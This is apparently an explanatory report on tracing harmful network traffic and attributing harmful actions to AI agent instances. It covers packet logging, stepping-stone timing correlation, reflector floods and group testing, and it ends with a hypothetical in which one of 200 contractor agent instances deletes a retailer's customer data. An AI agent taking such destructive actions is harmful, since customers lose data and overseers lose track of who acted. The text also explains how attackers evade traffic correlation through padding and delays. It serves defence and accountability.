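The router records these fingerprints in a Bloom filter, a compact table that can show whether an item is probably in a set. The table is a row of m bits, all 0 at first. For each packet, the router computes k different hashes of the 28 bytes, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. Suppose k is 3 and a packet's hashes are 4, 11 and 17. To find out later whether the router forwarded this packet, an investigator computes the hashes again and looks at bits 4, 11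 and 17. If any bit is 0, the router did not forward the packet. If all three are 1, it probably did, but other packets may have set those bits.

The chance of such a false positive follows from how full the table is. After n packets, the router has set a bit kn times. Each time, it missed a given bit with probability 1 − 1/m, so the bit is still 0 with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), which is very close to e^(−kn/m). A packet that the router never forwarded matches only if all k of its bits are 1:

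P ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With three hashes and five bits of table per packet, P is (1 − e^(−0.6))^3, or 9.2%. Eight hashes and twelve bits per packet reduce it to 0.3%. If a router kept using the three-hash table for twice as many packets as planned, P would rise to 34%, so the router has to start a new table at regular intervals.

To request a trace, the victim's side supplies the packet, the last router it passed through and the approximate time. SPIE collects the routers' tables for that time and checks the last router first, then its neighbours. Whenever a router's table matches the packet, SPIE checks that router's neighbours too, and it stops when it finds no more matches. Each router uses its own hash functions, so a packet that matches one table by accident is no more likely to match the next.

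Accidental matches therefore die out. Suppose each router has d neighbours and each table has a false positive rate of p/d. A router on the true route then adds p false neighbours on average, these add p² more, and so on. For a route of n routers, the average total is at most n × p/(1−p). With p = 1/8 and 32 routers, the limit is fewer than five false routers. Snoeren and colleagues simulated traces on the network of a national internet company with about 70 main routers, and the number of false routers was well below this limit.

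The method's weakness is that the logs last only briefly. Snoeren and colleagues assume that a victim can identify the packet and ask for a trace within one minute. At five bits per packet, one minute of logs takes 23.4 gigabytes on a large router with 32 of the fastest links of the time. Memory grows in proportion to the time covered, so a full day would take about 34 terabytes. Once a trace has begun, SPIE copies the tables to other machines, so the investigator has as long as necessary to finish it. But a victim who discovers the damage the next morning is too late to start one. Snoeren and colleagues suggest deleting old fingerprints gradually and at random, which would keep large floods traceable for longer, but not single packets.

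Gateways that rewrite addresses also make tracing harder, because they change the bytes from which the router computes the fingerprint. SPIE can trace a packet past such a gateway only if the gateway can reverse its changes, which Snoeren and colleagues expect to be straightforward.

### Relays and the timing of packets

An attacker who wants to log in to a machine and give it commands needs to receive its replies, unlike one who floods a website. Zave and Rexford (2020), in *Patterns and Interactions in Network Security*, explain that TCP, a protocol for two-way connections, carries no data until both sides have exchanged opening messages. If the opening message has a false source address, the reply goes elsewhere and the connection never starts.

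Such attackers can instead hide behind stepping stones, which are machines that relay their connection. Suppose Bob breaks into Charlie's machine and uses it to log in to Alice's. Alice receives packets that Charlie's machine created, with its genuine address. Marks, router messages and logs can lead her only to Charlie's machine, because Bob's own packets stopped there.

To trace a connection past the relay, someone has to observe the traffic on both sides and match the outgoing connection to an incoming one. Encryption makes comparing their contents useless. But when Bob types a command, Charlie's machine passes it on almost at once, so both connections have similar bursts and pauses. *Detecting Stepping Stones* (2000) describes how to match connections by the size and timing of their packets. *Inter-Packet Delay Based Correlation for Tracing Encrypted Connections Through Stepping Stones*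 (Wang, Reeves and Wu, 2002) uses the delays between packets.

A match between two connections does not prove that an attacker is relaying traffic. The tests in *Detecting Stepping Stones* showed that many people at large sites relay connections for legitimate reasons. Unrelated connections can also look alike. In *Effective Pivot Attack Detection via System and Network Information* (2026), false alarms came from a web server that fetched material from other sites when visitors asked for a page, because its outgoing requests were about the same size as the incoming ones and followed soon after them.

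Mathews, Wright and Hopper (2026), in *Tracing the Chain*, measured how well a neural network called ESPRESSO can match connections that belong to the same chain. The network divides 36 seconds of traffic into 30-millisecond slices and counts the packets and bytes in each direction per slice. From these counts it computes a series of numbers for each connection, and training makes the numbers similar for connections in the same chain. Mathews and colleagues generated at least 10,000 artificial chains of one to three relays for each type of connection, and kept 1,000 of them for testing.

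They set a strict limit on false alarms, one in 100,000 unrelated pairs, because a busy network contains very many pairs. For SSH, a common encrypted protocol for controlling machines remotely, ESPRESSO then found 71% of the true pairs at the edge of the network. A change to the training raised this to 94.6%. They also tested the original version against an attacker who disguises the traffic with padding, meaning dummy packets, and with random delays:

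| Disguise | True pairs found |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0% |
| As many dummy packets as real ones | 49.6% |
| The same padding, and 25% of packets delayed by up to 1 second | 16.8% |
| The same padding, and 50% of packets delayed by up to half a second | 5.4% |
| The same padding, and 75% of packets delayed by up to 1 second | 0.4% |

Padding alone has a limited effect because the real bursts remain among the dummy packets, whereas delays change when the bursts occur. Delays also slow the attacker's connection, though an attacker running automated commands may not mind. Even without added padding or delays, ESPRESSO found only 0.4% of true pairs when the relays hid their traffic in DNS lookups, the requests that computers make to find the address for a website's name. The program that creates these connections sends data at its own intervals, which disturbs the timing much as added delays do.

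The real false alarm rate may also be higher than the measured rate. All the unrelated pairs came from other artificial chains, so the tests did not check whether ESPRESSO could distinguish an attack from ordinary web browsing or database traffic.

Observers can also add their own timing pattern to traffic, which is called flow watermarking. *Invisible Flow Watermarks for Channels with Dependent Substitution, Deletion, and Bursty Insertion* (2013) illustrates it with the same three people. Alice slightly delays some of the packets she sends back to Charlie's machine, in a pattern that only she knows. The machine relays them to Bob, and an observer on Bob's side looks for the pattern. Similarly, an organisation can add a pattern to every incoming connection at its border and cut off any outgoing connection that carries one.

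In a simple version, Alice could divide her packets into pairs and lengthen the gap within a pair to encode a 1 or leave it short to encode a 0. With 20 pairs, and if long and short gaps were equally common in other traffic, an unrelated connection would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 bits. Random delays at the relay would blur the difference between long and short gaps, and a single dummy packet would shift all the later pairs. Practical schemes therefore need to tolerate some errors while keeping the delays too small for Bob to notice. Mathews and colleagues report that attackers have found ways to detect and remove watermarks, and that few schemes address noise that an attacker adds on purpose.

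### The methods side by side

The packet counts for the marking and message schemes are for a single attacker, with ten routers on the route where the length matters.

| Method | Packets needed | Who stores data | Is one packet enough? | Does it work past a relay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic marking | About 1,300 | The victim | No | No |
| ICMP traceback messages | About 117,000 | The victim | No | No |
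| Marking by the first router | About 8 | The victim | No | No |
| Hash-based logging | 1 | Every router, for about a minute | Yes | No |
| Timing correlation | Enough to show a pattern, such as 36 seconds of traffic | Observers on both sides of the relay | No | Yes, unless the relay adds enough delay |
| Flow watermarking | Enough to carry the pattern | Whoever adds the pattern, who must share it with the observer | No | Yes, unless the relay disturbs the pattern |

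Of these methods, only hash-based logging can trace a single packet, and it requires the most from routers. Timing methods require nothing from the routers along the way, but someone must already be monitoring the right connection on the far side of the relay.

### Why traceback never spread

None of the router-based schemes came into wide use. When the IETF set up a working group on traceback messages, Linux Today's *Denial-of-service threat gets IETF's attention* reported that the group planned to submit a proposed standard the following January. Bellovin and colleagues last updated their draft in February 2003, and it then expired. *ICSTrace* (Xiao and Xu, 2019) reported that no traceback system was yet fit to deploy, because all the main methods required new services or a redesign of the internet.

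A company that adds marking or logging to its routers pays for it, but the victim of an attack is often another company's customer. The victim also gains little until many other companies have done the same. Only four of the ten marking schemes that Brust and Kiremire compared are supposed to work when just some routers take part. When a trace that relies on logs reaches the border between two companies' networks, one company must answer the other's queries before the trace can continue. Snoeren and colleagues doubted that companies would cooperate enough for this.

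Victims could also defend themselves without knowing the source. Zave and Rexford name two main defences against floods: networks filter out the attack packets, and both networks and their customers add capacity to absorb the rest. A website's owner can benefit from either without waiting for other networks to change their routers.

*LiHA* (2026) lists several defences besides traceback that try to prevent false addresses. A receiver can compare a packet's hop counter with the distance it should have travelled from its claimed source. A local network can tie each address to one physical connection, but must then keep its records up to date. Cryptographic authentication gives the strongest protection, and one system has checked packets at 100 gigabits per second.

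The simplest defence is still ingress filtering, which stops spoofed packets from leaving a network. *Grey Rhino Warning* (2025) distinguishes this outbound filtering from inbound filtering, which stops spoofed packets from entering. Researchers can reliably measure outbound filtering, but inbound filtering is harder to measure.

CAIDA, a research group that studies the internet, asks volunteers to run a program that tries to send spoofed packets out of their networks. In November 2026, CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* gave these results for the previous year:

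| Tests | Networks tested | Networks that let out some spoofed packets |
|---|---|---|
| IPv4, without an address-rewriting gateway | 777 | 202 (26%) |
| IPv4, all tests | 2,686 | 579 (22%) |
| IPv6 | 842 | 244 (29%) |

The 22% figure probably makes filtering look more common than it is. In 1,559 of the 2,686 networks, a gateway that rewrites addresses blocked the spoofed packets, so the tests do not show whether the network itself would have stopped them. There has also been little progress. Researchers from the same project, writing for the Internet Society (2013), estimated that about 25% of networks allowed spoofing. Both figures depend on which volunteers ran the program, which could easily hide a small change.

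Traffic measurements suggest a larger gap. *Martians Among Us* (2025) cites a study of a large European internet exchange, where many networks pass traffic to one another. The study found that 72% of the members sent packets with source addresses that should never appear on the public internet, and concluded that most members did not filter outgoing traffic. But *Martians Among Us* notes that such packets can also point to a different kind of misconfiguration.

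Filtering has the same weakness as traceback, because a network that filters its outgoing packets mainly protects other networks. CAIDA tries to make up for this by sending network operators' mailing lists a monthly report naming networks from which it has received spoofed packets. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026), which covers tests in the United States and Canada, lists six networks that appeared to have fixed the problem that month.

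## What happens when harmful and ordinary traffic are mixed

Routers mark packets without checking their contents. A customer's order and an attacker's junk request are equally likely to be marked, so a victim who uses every mark that arrives will rebuild the customers' paths along with the attackers'. An investigator with a hash-based log can likewise trace any packet, harmless or not. Somebody therefore has to decide which packets are harmful before the trace begins.

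Traceback researchers have mostly assumed that the victim can tell attack packets from ordinary ones. Song and Perrig start from attack packets that the victim has somehow already identified, and their false-positive counts cover only routers, not innocent senders. Barak-Pelleg and colleagues expect the victim to distinguish attackers' marks from legitimate ones easily, because an attacker usually sends far more packets than anyone else.

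That is reasonable in a crude flood. The compressed scheme of Savage and colleagues needs about 1,300 packets to rebuild a route, so a customer who sends 50 leaves far too few marks, while an attacker who sends 100,000 leaves plenty. But volume doesn't help when each attacking machine sends about as much as a customer does, or when a single request does the damage, as in the retailer's case.

### Why most flagged senders can be innocent

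Suppose the web shop receives 10,000 flows, each a series of packets from one sender, and five of the senders are attackers. The shop's detector flags 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of innocent senders (its false positive rate).

| | Flows | Share flagged | Flows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 5 | 99% | 4.95 |
| Innocent senders | 9,995 | 1% | 99.95 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 104.9 |

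The detector flags about 105 flows, and under 5% of them come from attackers. If the shop traces all 105, about 100 of the paths will lead to innocent users, even if the tracing is perfect.

More generally, if attackers make up a share a of all flows, and the detector has a detection rate of t and a false positive rate of f, then the share of flagged flows that really come from attackers is

ta / (ta + f(1−a))

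When attackers are very rare, the false positive rate matters much more than the detection rate. A detector that caught every attacker would raise the share of correct flags only from 4.7% to 4.8%. To raise that share to half, the shop would have to cut the false positive rate to about one in 2,000. The same arithmetic applies to searching a provider's logs for one account among very many.

A second test can help a great deal. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, about 4.9 attackers and one innocent sender will fail both tests, so 83% of the senders flagged twice are attackers. But independence is hard to arrange. Two tests that both flag unusually fast requests, for example, will tend to flag the same innocent customers who send requests quickly.

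In a large attack, a flagged flow is more likely to come from an attacker. If attackers sent half of the 10,000 flows, they would also have sent 99% of the flagged ones. But the shop would then have to rebuild thousands of routes at once, and the compressed marking scheme breaks down at that scale.

### Floods from honest servers

Even a perfect classifier can lead the victim to the wrong machines. *An Analysis of Using Reflectors for Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (Paxson, 2001) examines floods in which every packet reaching the victim comes from a legitimate server and carries that server's real address.

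A reflector is any machine that answers when it receives a packet, which includes ordinary web servers and routers. The attacker's hijacked machines send requests, with the victim's address as the source, to a very large number of reflectors, whose replies flood the victim. The reflectors don't have to send more than they receive, because the purpose is to spread the flood over many sources. Paxson thought an attacker could easily find a million reflectors.

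The victim needs no traceback to find the reflectors, since their addresses are in the packets. But they are not the culprits, and a reflector's own log shows only requests that appear to come from the victim. To get any further, the operator of a reflector has to trace those requests, and each reflector handles very little of the attack. If S attacking machines each send F packets a second, spread evenly over R reflectors, then each reflector sends the victim

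S × F / R

packets a second. With 1,000 attacking machines, 1,000 packets a second from each, and a million reflectors, the victim receives a million packets a second but only one from each reflector.

Packets from any one attacking machine are rarer still, reaching a given reflector about once every 17 minutes. Probabilistic marking needs 1,300 packets to trace a route, so the reflector's operator would need 15 days to trace that machine, whereas the victim of a direct flood would have enough packets in 1.3 seconds. In general, spreading the packets over R reflectors slows any method that depends on packet volume by a factor of R.

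Hash-based logging doesn't have this problem because it can trace a single packet. Paxson says an attacker who faces such logs should instead give each attacking machine only a few reflectors, so that one operator's traces cannot expose many machines. Sending traceback messages to a packet's source address also works, and Paxson notes that its effectiveness depends on the number of attacking machines, not reflectors.

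A victim that can't trace the attack can still try to filter the replies. For example, replies from web servers normally come from port 80, and a victim can drop everything from that port if it can do without visiting other websites for a while. Paxson reviewed the main kinds of reflected traffic and concluded that victims could filter out most of them without too much disruption. The exceptions included replies from the servers that most victims need for looking up website names.

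Some reflectors, such as web proxies, work at a higher level. A web proxy fetches pages on request and usually has to hold a real two-way connection with the requester, so its log will contain a genuine address. An AI agent can be in a similar position. If one of the contractor's instances deletes a record because another instance asked it to, the database request leads to the instance that deleted the record. The investigator then needs that instance's record of incoming messages to trace the request further back.

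Researchers have also found ways to trace reflected attacks without help from routers along the path. In *BGPeek-a-Boo*, Krupp and Rossow set up honeypots, decoy servers that attackers mistake for usable reflectors. When an attack passes through a honeypot, they change the routes they announce to the internet so that a chosen network temporarily cannot reach the honeypot. If the attack traffic stops, it was coming from or through that network. They repeat this with other networks to narrow down the origin.

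*Identifying the Scan and Attack Infrastructures* describes a way to start tracing earlier, while attackers are still scanning the internet for reflectors. The researchers gave each scanner a distinct fingerprint and later recognised it in the attacks, which let them link over 58% of attacks to a scanner with more than 99.9% confidence. They then used the packets' hop counters to estimate distances and identified 34 networks as sources of attacks, with 98% certainty. Both methods lead to a network, so someone inside that network still has to find the machine.

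### Floods that look like real visitors

Popularity can also overload a website. If a news programme mentions a web shop, thousands of people may visit within minutes, which network researchers call a flash crowd. Attackers imitate these crowds. *Botz-4-Sale* (Kandula, Katabi and colleagues, 2005) reports that professional attackers were hiring networks of tens of thousands of hijacked machines and moving away from simple floods. The machines requested pages as people would, with the aim of exhausting the website's processors, databases and disks. Such requests usually need a two-way connection, and therefore a real address, so the victim has thousands of genuine addresses and no obvious way to tell which belong to customers.

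One approach is to look for machines that behave too much alike. Yu, Zhou and colleagues studied the size and organisation of botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines, in *Discriminating DDoS Attacks from Flash Crowds Using Flow Correlation Coefficient*. They found that attack flows usually resemble one another more than the flows of a real crowd do. They measured this resemblance with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two series rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they have no such relation.

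Suppose three senders make these numbers of requests in four successive seconds:

| Sender | 1st second | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 42 | 9 | 38 | 11 |
| C | 20 | 28 | 30 | 22 |

All three average 25 requests a second, so a limit on volume would treat them the same. But the correlation between A and B is 0.99, and between A and C it is 0. A and B are probably running the same program. (A real test would need far more than four measurements, because short series often match by chance.)

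An attacker can weaken this evidence by giving each machine its own random timing. The method would also work poorly for the retailer, because its 200 instances run the same software on the same model, and their traffic may well look alike even when all of them behave properly.

### Testing suspects in groups

A defender can change which senders share a resource and see where the trouble appears, instead of studying each sender's traffic. The mathematics comes from group testing, which began with blood tests. A laboratory mixes samples from several people and tests the mixture. A negative result clears the whole group with one test.

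Khattab, Gobriel and colleagues (2008), in *Live Baiting for Service-Level DoS Attackers*, apply this to attackers who send legitimate-looking requests. Khattab (2008), in *A Defense Framework Against Denial-of-Service in Computer Networks*, illustrates the principle with ten people, of whom numbers 2, 6 and 8 are the ones to find:

| Test | People in the group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 7, 8, 9 | Positive |
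| 2 | 1, 3, 7, 9, 10 | Negative |
| 3 | 4, 6, 8, 10 | Positive |
| 4 | 1, 4, 5, 7 | Negative |

Test 2 clears people 1, 3, 7, 9 and 10, and test 4 also clears 4 and 5, which leaves only 2, 6 and 8. This example is lucky, because four tests have only 16 possible combinations of results and there are 120 ways to choose three people out of ten. For most other trios, these four groups would leave some innocent people under suspicion.

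In live baiting, the tests are virtual servers called buckets, each with a small share of the website's capacity. The website gives each client tokens for a randomly chosen set of buckets, and the client attaches one token to each request. A cryptographic code in each token prevents clients from making their own. At regular intervals, the website checks which buckets received more requests than their limit. It first suspects every client, then clears those assigned to at least one bucket that stayed within its limit, and blocks the rest.

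The chance that an innocent client stays under suspicion is easy to work out. Suppose there are d attackers and T buckets, and each client has a probability p of belonging to any given bucket. A bucket clears an innocent client if the client belongs to it, with probability p, and none of the attackers do, with probability (1−p)^d. The client remains a suspect only if all T buckets fail to clear it:

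(1 − p(1−p)^d)^T

The share of innocent clients who remain under suspicion is lowest when p = 1/(d+1), where p is the chance that a client is assigned to any given bucket and d is the number of attackers. The reason is much the same as in packet marking, where a router must write its mark and later routers must not overwrite it. With 100 attackers and 1,000 buckets, the best p is 1/101, so each client gets about ten buckets, and 2.6% of innocent clients remain under suspicion. To reduce this to 0.1%, the website needs about 1,900 buckets. The percentage doesn't depend on the total number of clients, so the website needs no more buckets for a million clients than for a thousand, though the same percentage of a million includes many more innocent people.

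Khattab tested the method in a simulation with 10,000 legitimate clients, whose sessions followed patterns from real web traffic. In one run, 100 attackers began sending requests and the average response time almost doubled. The website checked its buckets every 90 seconds. After the first check it blocked the attackers, and response times returned to normal.

These attackers were easy to notice because each was about 500 times as active as an ordinary client. Together they started 100 sessions a second, compared with 20 for all the legitimate clients. The website missed most of the attackers when it checked every 30 seconds, because they had not yet overfilled all their buckets. At intervals much longer than 90 seconds, bursts of ordinary requests also overfilled some buckets, so the website blocked more innocent clients.

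With up to 50 attackers and checks every 90 seconds, the method missed almost none of them and had a false positive rate below 0.5%. At a rate of 0.5%, a website with 10,000 ordinary clients would block 50 of them by mistake. If there were also 50 attackers, about half of the clients it blocked would be innocent.

An attacker can also hold back by leaving some of its buckets alone, since the client chooses which token to attach and one quiet bucket is enough to clear it. By Khattab's formula, with 100 attackers and 1,000 buckets, attackers who spare each of their buckets with 10% probability escape about a third of the time. The website can require several quiet buckets before clearing a client, but then it also clears fewer innocent clients. Attackers who hold back do less damage, which helps in a flood but would help the retailer less, because every deletion matters to it.

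### Reshuffling and repeated observation

Live baiting assigns each client to many groups at once, but a defender can instead use one grouping at a time and keep changing it. *Catch Me If You Can* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2014) describes a defence in which a website under attack starts new copies of its server and redistributes the clients of the attacked servers among them. Persistent attackers follow to the new servers, so any new server that stays healthy probably has no attackers. Its clients can remain there while the website reshuffles the rest. In simulations and a prototype on Amazon's cloud, a small number of shuffles was enough to contain large attacks, and each shuffle delayed users by a few seconds.

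A website can contain an attack without identifying every attacker. Yang, Misra and Rubenstein, in *A Modeling Approach to Classifying Malicious Cloud Users via Shuffling*, calculate how many shuffles it takes to classify each user. Their website has 12,000 sessions, 2,000 of which belong to attackers, on 1,000 servers with 12 sessions each. A server detects an attack only if it has at least three attackers. After every random shuffle, each session gains a point if its server is under attack and loses one if not.

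A server reports an attack when it has at least three attackers on it. An attacker needs only two others to be on a reporting server, which happens in about 57% of shuffles, while an innocent session needs three, which happens in about 27%. One shuffle is therefore weak evidence, but after 41 shuffles attackers have an average score of about 6 and innocent sessions about −19. A threshold of −7 then classifies 97.7% of each group correctly, though about 230 innocent sessions are still misclassified as attackers. That may be tolerable when there are 2,000 attackers, but if there were only a handful, nearly all the accusations would be false.

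A further weakness of defences that reshuffle users only after an attack is their delay in reacting. Some of these defences move users between proxies, which are machines that stand between users and the real server. In *A Moving Target Defense Approach to Mitigate DDoS Attacks against Proxy-Based Architectures*, Venkatesan, Albanese and colleagues (2016) exploited the delay to develop a new attack on such systems, which they call proxy harvesting.

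Sometimes an investigator doesn't have to move anybody, because the groups change on their own. Danezis shows this in *Statistical Disclosure Attacks* for mixes, which are relays for anonymous messages. A mix waits until it has a message from each of b senders and then sends them all out together, so an observer cannot tell who wrote to whom. Suppose Alice writes to one of her m regular contacts in every round, while the other b−1 senders write to anyone among N possible recipients. Her message is hidden among the others in any single round, but over many rounds her contacts receive more messages than chance would explain.

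Let v be the list of probabilities with which Alice chooses each recipient, u the same list for the other senders, and O the average share of messages that each recipient gets over all the rounds. With enough rounds, O comes close to

O = (v + (b−1)u) / b

The observer knows O and b and can estimate u from general traffic, so solving for v reveals Alice's contacts:

v = bO − (b−1)u

According to Danezis, this works if m is less than N/(b−1), so that each contact receives more messages from Alice than from everybody else. The number of rounds t that the observer needs is

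t > l² × (√(m−1) + (m/N) × √((N−1)(b−1)))²

where l is 2 for 95% confidence about a given recipient and 3 for 99%. If Alice has five contacts among 1,000 possible recipients and each round has 20 messages, the observer needs 29 rounds for 95% and 66 for 99%. The higher level is worth the wait. With 995 other recipients, an error rate of 5% could add about 50 wrong names to the five right ones.

The retailer and the contractor could use the same idea if the contractor kept a record of when each instance was running. The culprit must have been running during every harmful deletion, and the others during only some of them. If each instance runs half of the time, independently of the others, every harmful deletion rules out about half of the remaining innocent ones. If each runs 90% of the time, it takes about 50 harmful deletions to narrow the list to the culprit and one innocent instance. If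 all 200 run all the time, the record rules out none of them.

### Two credentials for 200 agents

The retailer could speed this up by deciding who shares a login. Suppose it issues the contractor two new credentials in place of the old one, and the contractor gives each of them to 100 instances at random. The deletion that has already happened is no help, since all 200 instances used the same credential at the time. But the next harmful deletion will arrive under one of the new credentials, and this clears the 100 instances that hold the other. The contractor then splits the remaining 100 at random between the two credentials and waits again. In the worst case, the candidate set shrinks like this:

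200 → 100 → 50 → 25 → 13 → 7 → 4 → 2 → 1

The search takes up to eight harmful actions, because seven halvings can separate only 128 instances and eight can separate 256. It takes longer if the contractor tosses a coin for each instance instead of dividing the suspects evenly. With coin tosses, an average of 199/2^k innocent instances remain suspects after k harmful actions. The chance that the culprit is the only suspect left is 46% after eight harmful actions and reaches 95% after 12.

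This does a lot of damage if a customer loses data with every harmful action. The retailer can avoid most of it by requiring a person to approve every deletion, so that an attempt provides evidence but does no harm. The retailer still has to wait for the responsible instance to try again, so this method can't find an instance that makes the mistake only once or stops running before it repeats it.

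The method assumes only one culprit. If the fault lies in the model or in the instructions that all 200 instances share, any of them might make the next harmful deletion. The search could still end with one suspect after eight actions, but that suspect would be no more to blame than the rest. The contractor can guard against this by moving cleared instances to a third credential. A harmful deletion under that credential would show that there was more than one culprit or that an earlier step had gone wrong. The contractor can also check the last suspect by giving it its own credential and waiting for one more attempt.

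Detection has to be reliable as well. Merging duplicates involves deletions, so a reviewer may mistake a proper deletion for a harmful one. Suppose one alarm in ten is false and comes from a random instance among the remaining suspects. About half of these false alarms will come from the group without the culprit, and the retailer will then clear the culprit by mistake. The risk is 5% at each step, or about one in three over eight steps. Yang and colleagues' 41 shuffles are a rough guide to how much longer a search can take when there are many culprits and the alarm often fails to go off.

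More credentials make the search shorter. With ten credentials, the candidate set shrinks from 200 to 20, then to two, then to one, so three harmful actions are enough to identify the instance. With 200 credentials, one for each instance, the first harmful action identifies the instance that sent it.

### The cost to everyone else at a shared address

Website owners often restrict the address that harmful traffic came from without trying to identify who sent it. In October 2025, Giotsas and Fayed published *One IP address, many users*, which measures how this affects people who share addresses. It uses data from Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects the traffic of many websites.

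They were mainly interested in carrier-grade address sharing, in which an internet provider that is short of addresses puts many customers behind one. Hundreds or even thousands of people may share an address this way. These customers didn't choose to share an address and usually don't know that they do, unlike people who use a VPN, a service that routes their traffic through its own addresses.

Giotsas and Fayed first had to identify which addresses were shared, since web requests don't include this information. They collected examples from network measurements, public records and lists of VPN addresses: more than 200,000 carrier-shared addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and almost 900,000 addresses with a single subscriber. They then trained a classifier on traffic from these addresses, and it correctly classified about 98% of the examples they had set aside. Most of its errors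 were VPN or proxy addresses misclassified as carrier-shared.

With this classifier, they compared how much automated traffic came from each kind of address and how websites treated it:

| | Carrier-shared addresses | Other addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that looked automated, mean | 7% | 13.1% |
| Requests that looked automated, median | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| How often websites limited their requests | Three times as often | |

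The means differ because some of the other addresses send only automated requests, while most shared addresses carry a mixture that comes mostly from people. Website owners nevertheless limited shared addresses three times as often. Giotsas and Fayed think this is probably because many people's requests add up. If a website allows 100 requests a minute per address and a typical visitor makes five, 21 visitors sharing an address will exceed the limit without any of them doing anything wrong. The figures don't show how many of the restrictions were mistaken, since attackers must have used some of the shared addresses.

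The burden is also uneven. North America and Europe received most of the large blocks of addresses decades ago, and the countries with the most internet users per address are mostly in Africa and South Asia. African internet providers rely more on carrier-grade sharing, and Giotsas and Fayed found signs that they also put more customers behind each shared address. A website that blocks a shared address because of one user therefore tends to shut out more people in Africa than elsewhere.

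A website that knows an address is shared can set a higher limit for it or examine requests individually. But it might not recognise the contractor's gateway as shared. Giotsas and Fayed's classifier relies mainly on how varied the traffic is. Thousands of people sharing an address use different devices and visit different sites, while a single busy program sends many similar requests. Two hundred copies of one agent would probably look more like the single program.

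## What counts as one agent instance, and who must be identified

The retailer's contractor counts 200 agent instances. They have so much in common that they could also be counted as one agent, and if some of them start helpers, there are more than 200. *The Pando Problem* compares AI systems with Pando, a Utah aspen grove whose trunks are genetically identical and share their roots. A geneticist may count one plant there, while a forester deciding which trunk to cut counts thousands. Someone looking for the source of a harmful action is in much the same position as the forester and needs to tell the instances apart.

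### Where one instance ends and another begins

In simple cases, it is enough to define an agent instance as one running copy with its own context, the material the model works from at each call. But a harness can shorten the context, copy it, or hand it to another model. These cases need a stricter definition, in which an instance is one context, from the moment a harness opens it, together with all the model calls and actions that add to it in a single unbranched sequence. A run that starts from a saved copy is a new instance, unless it is the only continuation of the latest state.

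The rule about copies prevents a contradiction. Suppose a run edits a record, the harness saves the run's state, and the run then deletes a customer's data. Later, the harness reloads the saved state, and the reloaded run sends an email. The edit is part of the history of both the deletion and the email. If a shared past were enough to make two actions the work of one instance, the deletion and the email would have the same source, even though the deletion played no part in the context that produced the email.

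**A run whose context the harness summarises.** Models can take in only a limited amount of text, so the harness of a long-running agent may replace older material with a summary and continue the run. This is still one instance because the line of actions doesn't split. But *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) warns that a summary may not preserve everything relevant to the task. If the summary left out the contractor's instruction not to delete a record that has no matching duplicate, the last model call before the deletion would not show that the instruction had existed. The investigator needs the earlier text, the summary and a record that connects them.

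Suppose a run crashes at 10:20 and the harness restores it from the state saved at 10:00. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* requires the harness to replay the recorded events of those 20 minutes before the agent resumes work. If the harness skips this step and the harmful deletion happened at 10:10, the restored run's context contains no trace of it. The source of the deletion is the run that crashed, and the investigator needs that run's log and the times of the save and the reload. If something the run read before 10:00 caused the deletion, the restored run may repeat the mistake.

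Two copies with identical prompts are two instances, because each has its own context. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) applies the same principle to permissions: matching files never make two runs the same holder of authority, since anyone could install the files twice or restore them after losing permission to use them. A name stored in the files can't distinguish the copies, because copying an agent's directory to a second server also copies its identifier (Zhao and Zhao, *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, 2026). The investigator therefore needs every action to be recorded with a label that the harness gave the run when it started.

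When a parent agent starts sub-agents, each sub-agent has its own context and is a separate instance. The sub-agent that sends the deletion request is the immediate source, but the mistake may be in the task its parent gave it, so the investigator needs both agents' records and the message between them. Even these may not identify one agent at fault. One sub-agent might mark records as duplicates because the names match, and another might delete everything marked as a duplicate. Each step would be reasonable if the other agent were more careful. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, and say that only the participating agents as a group can be considered the cause of the outcome.

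**A run that switches models midway** is still one instance because its context continues, but two providers may now hold parts of its record. The investigator has to know which model produced the output that led to the harmful action. Zhao and Zhao kept an agent's identity file, memory and task records intact while replacing OpenAI's Codex with Anthropic's Claude. They don't claim that the agent behaved the same way afterwards, and a fault may well appear only under one of the models. What they treat as one agent can survive restarts and changes of server, so it may consist of many instances.

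These cases all depend on records kept outside the model. An agent's account of itself is a poor substitute, because a restored run may lack the relevant history and two copies may describe themselves identically. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark of how faithfully agents keep to an assigned identity, explicitly does not address whether two runs are the same for security purposes.

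### When the agent is known but its principal is not

Suppose the contractor's records do single out one instance. The retailer may still not know who is answerable for it. Reid and colleagues use the word principal for the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts, and they describe three ways to find the agent without finding its principal:

- **Shared credentials.** The agent uses a service account that belongs to several principals, or to none in particular. If the contractor had passed the retailer's login to a second firm, the login would no longer show which firm's agent had acted.
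- **Agents that serve several users.** One agent may take requests from 30 employees without recording who asked for what. Its operator can identify the instance exactly and still not know whose request led to the deletion.
- **Gaps in the identity system.** The agent has its own identifier, but nothing links it to an accountable owner.

Reid and colleagues say that mature standards can already close all three gaps. An organisation can link each agent's identifier to a named owner and stop agents from borrowing people's logins. Many organisations seem far from doing this. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, report that software identities such as agents, service accounts and keys outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1 in businesses. They also say most organisations don't know who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm.

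An ownership record also has to show who owned the agent when it acted. If an employee leaves and a colleague takes over her agent, the record should not attribute the agent's earlier deletions to the colleague. *SoulAuth* (2026), a design for an identity system, therefore keeps past events tied to the identity recorded when they happened.

Attribution is harder when agents from several organisations interact, because each organisation logs its own side and nobody can join the logs without shared identifiers. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to issue identifiers to every agent, and people who run agents on their own hardware may have no issuer at all. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It had more than 1.5 million agents, but the researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals, or one for every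 88 agents.

### The proposal in *How to Count AIs*

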